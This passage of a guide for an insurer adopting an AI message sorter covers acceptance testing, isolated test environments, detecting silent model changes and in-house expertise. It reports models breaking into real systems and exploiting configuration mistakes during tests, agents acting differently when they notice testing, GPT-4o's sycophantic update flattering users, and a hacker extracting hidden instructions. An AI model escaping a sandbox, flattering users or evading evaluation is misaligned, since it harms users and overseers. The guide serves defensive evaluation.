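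*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found no such bias in answers from three models after allowing for human ratings of the same answers. The bias therefore seems to depend on the models and the task, so a business should check for it. Choosing a judge from a different provider is an easy precaution. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A panel is also no substitute for people, because several models can agree and all be wrong.

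Human graders also disagree with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two graders whose work the researchers kept agreed on only two-thirds of the items. If the insurer's claims handlers disagree that often about what makes a good reply, they should write clearer criteria before concluding that the judge is at fault.

### What agents add

If the vendor offers an agent that can open claims, book plumbers and look up policies, the insurer needs a new list of harms and a new test, because the agent's mistakes can be worse than a wrong label.

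The test should start with permissions. For each thing the agent can do, the insurer can write a case in which doing it would be wrong. For example, a neighbour might ask for a customer's policy details, or someone might send a message requesting a payment to a new bank account. Even if the agent refuses one day, it might not refuse on another, so it is safer if the agent's account can't make payments at all. A member of staff can check this by logging in with the same permissions as the agent and trying to make a payment.

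Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. Singapore AISI therefore suggests measuring both the result and how the agent reached it. Testers can check that the agent followed the steps in order if the procedure is fixed, but if several routes are acceptable, it makes more sense to check the final state, such as whether the right claim is open. Testers should also compare what the agent did with what it says it did, because a customer wrongly told that a plumber is coming will stop looking for one. They should also test what happens when a tool fails, such as when the booking service doesn't respond.

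One successful run is little evidence that a system will succeed again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report only an agent's success rate on a first attempt, often from a single run. Researchers who repeat a task also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that pass@k shows whether retrying can turn a failure into a success, and pass^k shows whether the system succeeds consistently. The insurer should care mostly about pass^k, because a stranded driver needs the system to work on the first attempt.

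*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8) is 100%, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) is only 2.2%. The 2.2% is a rough estimate because it comes from just ten runs. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and the runs were independent, all eight would succeed about 17% of the time, so the agent would still regularly fail customers.

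Successful runs can also differ in the steps the agent takes and in what they cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent both are across runs. An agent is harder to audit if it reaches the right result by a different route each time, and harder to budget for if its costs vary widely.

### A test environment cut off from live systems

An agent under test can do real damage, so it needs an environment that looks like the real one but can't reach it. Even specialists have got this wrong. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July were possible because a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner left an internet connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched its records of other internal tests and found configuration mistakes that models had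 used, though none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

The insurer's agent is unlikely to break into anything, but it could easily send a real plumber to an invented address or email a real customer about a flood that never happened. The insurer can take some fairly simple precautions:

- Use a copy of the claims system that contains only invented customers.
- Give the agent passwords that don't work anywhere else.
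- Replace email, payments and the booking service with stand-ins that record each request and return a realistic answer.
- Block all outgoing connections at the network, and then try to reach a live system from inside to confirm that the block works. Telling the agent that it is offline is not enough.
- Agree in writing whether the insurer or the vendor is responsible for each of these.

The stand-ins have to be realistic, partly because the agent may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. It also helps to give the invented customers names that no real customer has, so that staff can search the live claims system and the outgoing mail for those names after the test. If one turns up, the test environment was not cut off from live systems, and the insurer should fix that before testing the agent again.

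## How to notice a change and decide whether to retest

An acceptance test measures a system as it was on the day of the test. The provider or the vendor may later change the system, or customers may start writing about different things. The insurer still receives "urgent" and "routine" labels in the same format, so it may not notice that more of them are wrong.

### What can change without the customer acting

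Seven things can change while the insurer does nothing. Pinning the model to a fixed, dated release prevents only some of them.

| What changes | How it could happen to the insurer | Does pinning prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model release | The provider points the model's name at a newer release | Yes, until the provider retires the old one |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor rewrites its definition of "urgent" | No |
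| Filters | A new filter blocks messages that mention an overdose | No |
| Routing | Some messages go to a different model or a wrongly configured server | It should, but the customer has to trust the provider |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save money | Not necessarily |
| Tools | The vendor updates the program that reads attachments | No |
| Incoming data | The insurer opens a voice line, or a storm brings hundreds of messages about roofs | No |

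Changes like these are fairly common at some providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for a total of more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The researchers flagged only large shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

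Hidden instructions can change without the provider's management knowing. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on the social network X with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

### What a pinned version freezes

A pinned version should freeze the trained model itself. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing its name. But when Chauvin and colleagues monitored a GPT-4o release dated August 2024 through OpenAI's programming interface, they detected no change between June and December 2025.

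The software that runs the model can change without a new version number. For example, Willison (2025) describes a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software that reduced the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours.

Providers sometimes change a model because someone has found a new way around its safeguards, so a customer that stays pinned to the old release may keep the weakness. The insurer should still pin, because it can then choose when to move and test the new release first, but it should review that choice every few months.

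### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

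The results of OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on malicious users. A small group of ordinary users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Expert staff also talked to the model at length, and some said it felt slightly off. But none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the experts had no test results to support their impression. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

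By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, partly from users' feedback. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints that the chatbot had become too agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

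OpenAI had expected the update's effects to be subtle, so it did not announce the update. Outsiders had to work out what had changed. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker, known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions and compared them with those in use after OpenAI withdrew the update.

Such an update might not have harmed a system that only sorts messages, but one that writes replies could have assured an angry customer that the policy covered their weak claim. The insurer would catch this only if its test included customers who were confidently wrong about their cover.

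### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the company had not meant to change the model.

The first was a routing mistake. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

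The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer.

The third involved numerical precision. In December 2024, engineers had found that the model sometimes dropped the most likely next word because two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in the software that picks out the likeliest words. That fault sometimes gave completely wrong results, and the same request could work once and fail the next time.

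Anthropic's usual checks missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and so still passes the test. Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary complaints until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read conversations, made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

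The insurer's own test could easily have missed the first bug too. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, only about five of 600 test messages would have gone there, and the model might have labelled all five correctly. In the worst hour, about 96 of the 600 would have gone there. Spreading a regular test over the week, including busy hours, is therefore better than running it all on Sunday night.

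Misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Two customers using the same pinned model could therefore have had quite different experiences in the same week.

Users sometimes suspect that providers switch to a cheaper model when demand is high. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and its account of the three bugs is consistent with that. But to customers, the effects of the bugs looked much the same as such a reduction would have.

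### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they objected.
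- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

The second change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The third went through weeks of internal testing, but a 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of tests run during the investigation. Unrelated experiments had also hidden the second bug from many of Anthropic's staff, and the company now wants more of them to use exactly the version that customers get.

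Customers who called the model directly through the API were unaffected, because all three changes were in Anthropic's own products. The insurer's vendor also builds its own software around a model and could make similar mistakes, probably with far fewer users to notice them. The insurer should give its clerks an easy way to report wrong labels and count the reports every week.

### Testing whether the named model is answering

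A customer can also test the model directly. The basic method comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A program then compares answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. From these counts it calculates a distance:

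distance = average match within the first set + average match within the second set − 2 × average match between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

In trials on models with alterations including lower numerical precision and hidden watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected changes much less often when the precision fell only slightly. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 differed from the models Meta had published. Perplexity's services failed every test, and Together.ai's passed every one. Liang co-founded Together.ai, though the researchers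 did not share the results with any provider before publication.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a lower-precision copy of the model wrote 20% of the answers, the same test did no better than chance. Asking the model its name is even less reliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one.

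Honest providers can also fail such a test because, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns, different hidden instructions or settings can look like a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve both problems. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. But it never detected a 10% substitution in one realistic set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

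*Real Money, Fake Models* reports that 11 of 24 services sold by three unofficial resellers failed a fingerprint check. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. The paper cautions that fingerprinting can support a claim that a reseller substituted another model but cannot prove it, and that a reseller that passes one week may fail the next.

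For systems that take actions, a model's choice of tools can serve as its fingerprint. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model picks in set situations with those a trusted copy picks, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

A customer that buys a closed model directly from its developer usually has no trusted copy to compare the service with, but it can compare the service with its own past behaviour. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both words starts producing only one.

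They monitored 53 services with five such prompts for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of the changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per service per year. The method doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and they found suitable prompts for only 78% of the services they searched.

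The insurer can use this idea even though it sees only labels. When it runs each test message three times, a few will get different labels from one run to the next. It could run 40 of these messages every week and record how often each is labelled urgent. If those rates suddenly shift, something has probably changed. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a sorting system, so the insurer should treat a shift as a reason to run a proper test, and should not take steady rates as proof that nothing has changed.

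### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what code a server is running. The code runs inside a protected part of the server's chip that even the operator cannot read or alter. At startup, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's computer compares this fingerprint with the expected one before sending any data.

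Some business customers can already buy this. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that checks the main processor and the graphics chip, and refuses the connection if the fingerprints don't match. Customers can also inspect the source code and rebuild it to confirm it produces the expected fingerprint.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is harmless. Cohere's list of what the hardware measures includes the firmware and the software that runs the model, but does not mention the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to check the weights too. The server would include a fingerprint of the weights in its signed evidence, and an auditor would certify test results for the same fingerprint. A customer could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that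 the model in use is the one that passed the test.

Cai and colleagues measured a modest overhead: total text output fell by under 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once. Cryptographic proofs, which would not depend on the chip's maker, are far slower. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites an efficient system that takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt.

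A greater obstacle is that customers can't turn on attestation themselves. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that attestation helps against a dishonest provider only if the provider agrees to be checked. According to *FlashProve-Next*, it also doesn't yet cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic runs Claude on both as well as on NVIDIA's chips. *OpenPcc* (2026) adds that outsiders can't easily verify Google's attested service because its code is closed, and that Anthropic has published only a general description of its design.

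Smaller companies that host open-weight models offer attestation more widely, but the quality varies. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* checks several of them every day. In a May 2026 snapshot, one of 22 entries passed every automated check, although some failed because the service did not respond. The registry also records that a customer's software detected a service answering with a Qwen model instead of the DeepSeek-V3.1 the customer had requested. *Private inference*, by the host Chutes, warns that customers still have to verify evidence that is in the right format.

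In late 2026, an ordinary customer can get attestation by choosing a supplier that offers it. The insurer probably shouldn't give up a more accurate system to get it, because attestation would not have stopped the vendor from cutting messages short.

### How much to retest

Repeating the whole acceptance test after every small change would waste staff time, and people would soon stop doing it. The insurer can sort changes into four groups in advance.

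| Retesting required | Kind of change | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, but record it | It can't affect what the model receives or what happens to the label | The vendor redesigns its billing page |
| Short regression test | The model and the rules are the same, but something around them has changed, or there is an unexplained warning sign | The provider moves the pinned version to new servers; the vendor fixes a typing error in the instructions; clerks report more wrong labels than usual |
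| Full acceptance test | The model, its precision, the instructions, a filter or the incoming messages have changed in a way that could alter many labels | A new model release; a longer message limit; a new voice line |
| New approval | The system can do something new, or its mistakes could do more harm | The system starts replying to customers; another company receives their data; clerks stop skimming the routine queue |

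A regression test repeats an earlier test to see whether anything has got worse. The short version might use 150 ordinary urgent messages, plus about 50 difficult ones that the insurer scores separately. It usually detects large problems but often misses smaller ones. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, a test of 150 messages would show five or more misses about 87% of the time. If the rate rose to 2.7%, the test would show that many about 37% of the time. A new model release therefore needs the full test, even if the provider says the release is minor.

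New approval means the manager who accepted the system's risks decides again whether to accept them. Good results on the old test aren't enough to make this decision, because that test doesn't measure the new harms.

Since many changes come without notice, the insurer should also run the short test every week. It costs very little. At a fifth of a cent per message, 200 messages cost 40 cents. Even the full test of 1,600 messages costs about $3.20, because the claims handlers have already labelled them. (An urgent security fix may have to go in first, with the test on the same day.)

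A fixed set of test messages can't show whether incoming messages have changed, so the insurer needs a separate check. It can keep weekly counts of message length, language, source and label. If the system usually marks about 700 messages a week as urgent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 50. After a larger drop, someone should read a sample of the routine queue to see whether the system is missing urgent messages or fewer are arriving, perhaps because of good weather.

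### Comparing two versions on the same messages

Suppose the vendor proposes moving to a new version of the model. The insurer approved the old version because it missed 1% of urgent messages, while clerks missed 3%. The insurer now runs both versions on the same 600 urgent messages.

| | New version correct | New version missed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version correct | 580 | 14 | 594 |
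| Old version missed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 584 | 16 | 600 |

The new version misses 14 messages that the old one caught, and catches 4 that the old one missed. Misses rise from 6 to 16, or from 1% to 2.7%. That is still fewer than the clerks miss, so the new version would pass the original standard. But over a year's 36,500 urgent messages, it would miss about 970 instead of 365.

The difference could still be luck. McNemar's test looks only at the 18 messages on which the versions disagree, since the other 582 give no information about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

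p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) ÷ 2^18 = 8,096 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.03

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways zero, one, two, three or four of the 18 disagreements could favour the new version. A result this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse at catching emergencies.

Its overall accuracy could still rise. Suppose the old version wrongly marked 5% of routine messages as urgent and the new one 2%. On an ordinary day with 1,900 routine messages, false alarms would fall from 95 to 38. Total errors would fall from 96 to about 41, and accuracy would rise from 95.2% to 98%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that it had cut errors by more than half, even though missed emergencies had nearly tripled.

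The insurer shouldn't accept an update just because the increase in missed emergencies has a p-value above 0.05. If the new version had missed nine messages that the old one caught, and caught the same four that the old one missed, p would be about 0.27. But if the difference were real, five extra misses in 600 would mean about 300 more missed emergencies a year. The insurer should decide beforehand how large an increase it could tolerate, and expect the vendor to show that the actual increase is smaller.

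It also helps to run the old version twice and compare the results, because labels can vary from run to run and some disagreements may have nothing to do with the update. Then someone should read the 14 new misses. If ten of them are about water damage, a clearer instruction might solve the problem, and the insurer can test the new version again, preferably on messages the vendor hasn't seen.

### Running both versions side by side

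Before switching, the insurer can run the new version silently on live messages for two weeks while clerks act on the old version's labels. About 1,400 urgent messages would arrive in that time, more than twice as many as in the test, and they would reflect what customers are writing about now. This would cost about an extra $4 a day.

Staff mainly need to read the messages that the two versions classify differently. At the error rates above, that would be roughly 60 messages a day, about an hour's work for one clerk. Staff should also read a random sample of the messages that both versions marked routine, because an emergency that both missed would not show up as a disagreement.

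If the new version does well, the insurer can give it a tenth of the messages for a few days before moving the rest. Anthropic promised a similar gradual release for some changes after its problems in spring 2026. This stage would include only about ten urgent messages a day, too few to reveal a rise in misses from 1% to 2.7%, but enough to reveal a new version that labelled everything routine or failed on attachments. The old version should stay available until the insurer is confident in the new one.

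All this requires access to both versions, which the insurer will have only until the provider retires the old one. The insurer should therefore save the label the old version gives each test message, with the date and version number. If the provider withdraws the old version without warning, the insurer can still make the paired comparison from the saved labels.

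## Which expertise to keep in house

For all this testing, the insurer needs someone who can choose the cases, understand the results and refuse an update that the vendor wants to install. A business has to know enough to judge the AI it buys, even if it couldn't build it. The nuclear industry has long had this problem, because the company that runs a reactor often did not design it.

### The intelligent customer

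Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any work it buys that could affect safety. According to ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the operator must know when it needs work done, specify the work, set standards for it, supervise it, and decide whether to accept the result.

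The operator can still contract out much of the work, even the writing of its safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. Its staff don't need to be able to do the detailed analysis, but they must be able to check the contractor's method, data and assumptions, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to ONR.

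ONR prefers that the people who keep control of safety be employees, but it also accepts "embedded" contractors, who have the same training and work under the same rules. The company that designed the plant never counts as part of this group, however closely it works with the operator. By the same standard, a helpful engineer at the vendor does not count as the insurer's own expertise.

Inspectors judge an operator partly by asking it to explain particular purchases. They ask how it decided it needed outside help, where the specification came from, why it chose that contractor, and how it established that the work was good enough. They also look for roles that only one person can fill, and ask what would happen if that person left. The insurer's board could ask the same questions about the message sorter. If the insurer's only evidence that the system works is a report from the vendor, it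 isn't yet an intelligent customer.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents, including the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. ONR does not estimate how much difference more in-house expertise would have made.

Like a nuclear operator, an insurer that uses AI cannot pass responsibility to its supplier, but it has much less access to knowledge of what it buys. ONR expects a new operator to plan how expert knowledge of the design will pass from the vendor to its own staff. No AI provider is likely to give the insurer comparable knowledge of a model, and even providers understand the inner workings of their models poorly. The operator can also write its own specification and supervise the work, whereas the insurer buys the same model as everyone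 else. An operator without enough competent staff has to answer to an inspector, but most businesses that use AI have no equivalent. The insurer therefore has to rely more on tests of behaviour than a nuclear operator would. However, ONR lets operators match their oversight to the risk, and sorting messages needs far less oversight than running a reactor.

### Model validation in banks

Banks offer a closer precedent, because they have long bought statistical models whose sellers keep the workings secret. US regulators published guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking regulators, acknowledges that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or method, but still applies the same principles. The bank should validate the product, or have an outsider do so, by checking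 whether it works as expected and where it fails. It should also learn what it can about the design and keep comparing the model's outputs with what later happens.

The guidance asks for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Expertise alone is not enough. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

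The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) is more specific about bought models. Under these principles, a bank should satisfy itself that someone has validated the vendor's model to the bank's own standards. It should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to the bank's business, and monitor the model using the bank's own outcomes. The insurer could monitor its model by tracing each burst pipe back to the customer's first message.

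Neither country's guidance settles how to validate a language model. The American guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are too new and changing too fast, but regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information on these systems. The American guidance is not binding and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

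The British principles cover models of any technology, but only at firms, excluding insurers, that have permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. An amendment in April 2026 extended the principles to certain models used in stress tests, as Lagan describes in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. The same month, Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told the chancellor they intended to build on the principles during 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that banks often class generative AI as high risk under the principles, which can make it harder to keep controls proportionate. Members also stressed the importance of judging models by their outcomes, which suits a customer that can't inspect the models themselves.

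### Why expertise is hard to buy at the last minute

A business that keeps no expertise in house and hires an expert when a problem comes up may know too little to use the advice well. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied corporate research, argued in 1990 that a firm's "absorptive capacity", its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, depends largely on what the firm already knows. A company's own research therefore produces discoveries and also helps it understand other people's. Such knowledge accumulates, so steady investment works better than occasional bursts.

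Cohen and Levinthal were writing about innovation, and it is an inference to apply their argument to buying software. But it seems to fit. If the insurer has never measured how many urgent messages its clerks miss, it won't know whether a consultant's finding of 1% is good or bad. It may not even know that it should ask. (Staff can also lose skills they once had by relying on AI, which is a matter for the next section.)

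### Five abilities

The minimum expertise is easier to identify by working backwards from a decision. Suppose the vendor offers the update from the previous section, which cuts total errors by more than half but nearly triples missed emergencies. The insurer needs five abilities to handle this offer properly.

| Ability | How it helps with the update | What the insurer can buy | What it should keep |
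| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing the work and its harms | Recognising that a missed burst pipe is much worse than a false alarm | Extra people to label messages | The definition of "urgent" and the ranking of harms |
| Designing tests and reading statistics | Seeing that 14 new misses against 4 new catches is probably not luck | A statistician to design and run the test | The pass mark, the private test messages, and someone who can explain the result |
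| Understanding the system's architecture and permissions | Finding out whether the model or one of the vendor's filters causes the new misses | A security tester | An up-to-date record of where messages go and what the system is allowed to do |
| Reading contracts and law | Knowing whether the insurer can stay on the old version, and for how long | A specialist lawyer | Someone who knows the notice periods and deadlines |
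| Authority to say no | Refusing the update even though the vendor and the claims director want it | Advice | The decision |

If the insurer lacks any of the five, it could easily accept the update. Its staff need not be able to train or build models, just as a nuclear operator's staff need not do the detailed analysis.

The insurer can outsource most of the work, but it should decide for itself what matters and how much risk to accept. One simple check is whether an employee can explain to the board, without the consultant in the room, what counted as urgent in the test, why the pass mark was 2%, and which kinds of message were left out. The consultant shouldn't come from the firm that installed the system or earn a commission on it.

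AI can also supply some of the expertise. A current model can run a statistical test in seconds or find the contract clause that bans testing, which is particularly useful to a firm that can't afford a statistician. It is sensible to use a model from a different provider and to try it first on a problem whose answer the firm already knows. But someone still has to notice that a question needs asking, and a model can't take responsibility for the stranded driver.

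### Who the checkers should report to

The PRA says people who validate a model should not have helped to develop it and should have no stake in whether the bank approves it. A bank can arrange this by giving them a separate reporting line and separate incentives, or by having an independent party review their results.

Suppose the insurer's claims director has promised the board that the message sorter will save money. The sorter will fail its acceptance test if one message it missed, about a damp patch, counts as urgent, and an analyst has to decide whether it does. If the analyst works for the claims director, "no" is the easier answer, and the analyst could sincerely believe it. It would be better if the analyst reported to the head of risk or the finance director.

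Independence also has drawbacks. Checkers who are blamed for failures but get no credit for savings may refuse too much, and people who aren't involved in the work may misunderstand it. The PRA therefore wants validators to know the line of business as well as the technique. The insurer can also let the claims director appeal to the chief executive, who would have to put any decision to overrule the checkers in writing.

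A separate reporting line doesn't guarantee good checking. The Federal Reserve's revised guidance says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. A separate team that only collects the vendor's documents is less useful than a claims handler who tests the system carefully.

### Three staffing sketches

The hours and posts below are illustrative and are based on the small firm using one or two AI systems, the 500-person company using about ten, and the bank using 300.

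| Ability | Firm of 20 | Company of 500 | Large bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work and its harms | One experienced employee, two hours a week | A claims handler, one day a week | Named staff in each line of business |
| Tests and statistics | The same employee, plus a statistician for two days a year | A half-time analyst | 25 validators |
| Architecture and permissions | An IT contractor, two days a year | An IT engineer, one day a week | Five engineers |
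| Contracts and law | A lawyer, one day a year | A company lawyer, half a day a week | Three lawyers |
| Authority to say no | A director who did not choose the system, one hour a month | A full-time head of AI assurance, who reports to the head of risk | A head of model risk, who reports to the chief risk officer |

The small firm would need about 112 hours of staff time a year, or roughly 7% of a full-time job, and would buy five days of outside help. That is probably reasonable if the system does important work, but hard to justify if it only saves someone an hour a week. Independent checking is also difficult in a firm this small, because the person who chose the software is often the only one who understands it. Two firms could solve this by reviewing each other's test results once a year.

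The company of 500 would need the equivalent of two full-time staff, mostly people who already work there. Its weak point is that nobody else does the job of the head of AI assurance. ONR expects operators to have contingency plans for such roles. The analyst could act as deputy and run at least one full acceptance test alone before the head is away.

The number of validators the bank needs depends on how often it checks each system. Suppose 100 of its systems are high-risk and need 40 days of validation every year, while the other 200 need ten days every two years. That comes to 5,000 days a year, or 25 people working 200 days each. The bank would also have internal auditors, who should check that the validation is rigorous without repeating it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement. Staff who use the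 tools would be the first line of defence, a risk team would monitor them, and internal auditors would verify the results.

### Who has this expertise now

The best evidence comes from American hospitals. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* summarises a study of 2,425 hospitals in 2023, led by Paige Nong. About 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, such as working less well for some groups of patients.

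Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system, or built their own models. The researchers think hospitals that build models are more likely to test them because both tasks take similar skills. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, but wealthier hospitals may simply be able to afford both.

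A later survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for different kinds of hospital. The figures below are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, and they appear to count only those that checked all or most of their models.

| Kind of hospital | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored models in use |
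| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Accuracy testing varied much more with system membership than with hospital size. In 2024, 76% of system members tested for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. That gap of 35 percentage points was up from 22 in 2023, when the shares were 66% and 44%. The gap between the largest and smallest hospitals was only nine points. These comparisons don't adjust for other differences, such as wealth, so membership may not be the whole cause.

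The true figures may be lower because the hospitals reported on themselves. MedTech Dive notes that concern about biased algorithms could have led some to overstate their testing in the 2023 survey. The surveys also do not show how good the tests were.

Many hospitals have adopted generative AI without first building up this expertise. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, looked at whether hospitals in 2024 tested their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after introduction. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 47% did all three for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three that widely. Yet 28% of the last group were already using generative AI. Among the hospitals that did all three, 40% were using generative AI and another 40% planned to start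 within a year. Some careful hospitals may have been waiting until they could test it.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their records supplier. Only 29% had built or adapted their own, whereas 55% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had their own models. Hospitals are therefore moving towards externally developed products, which they have been less likely to test.

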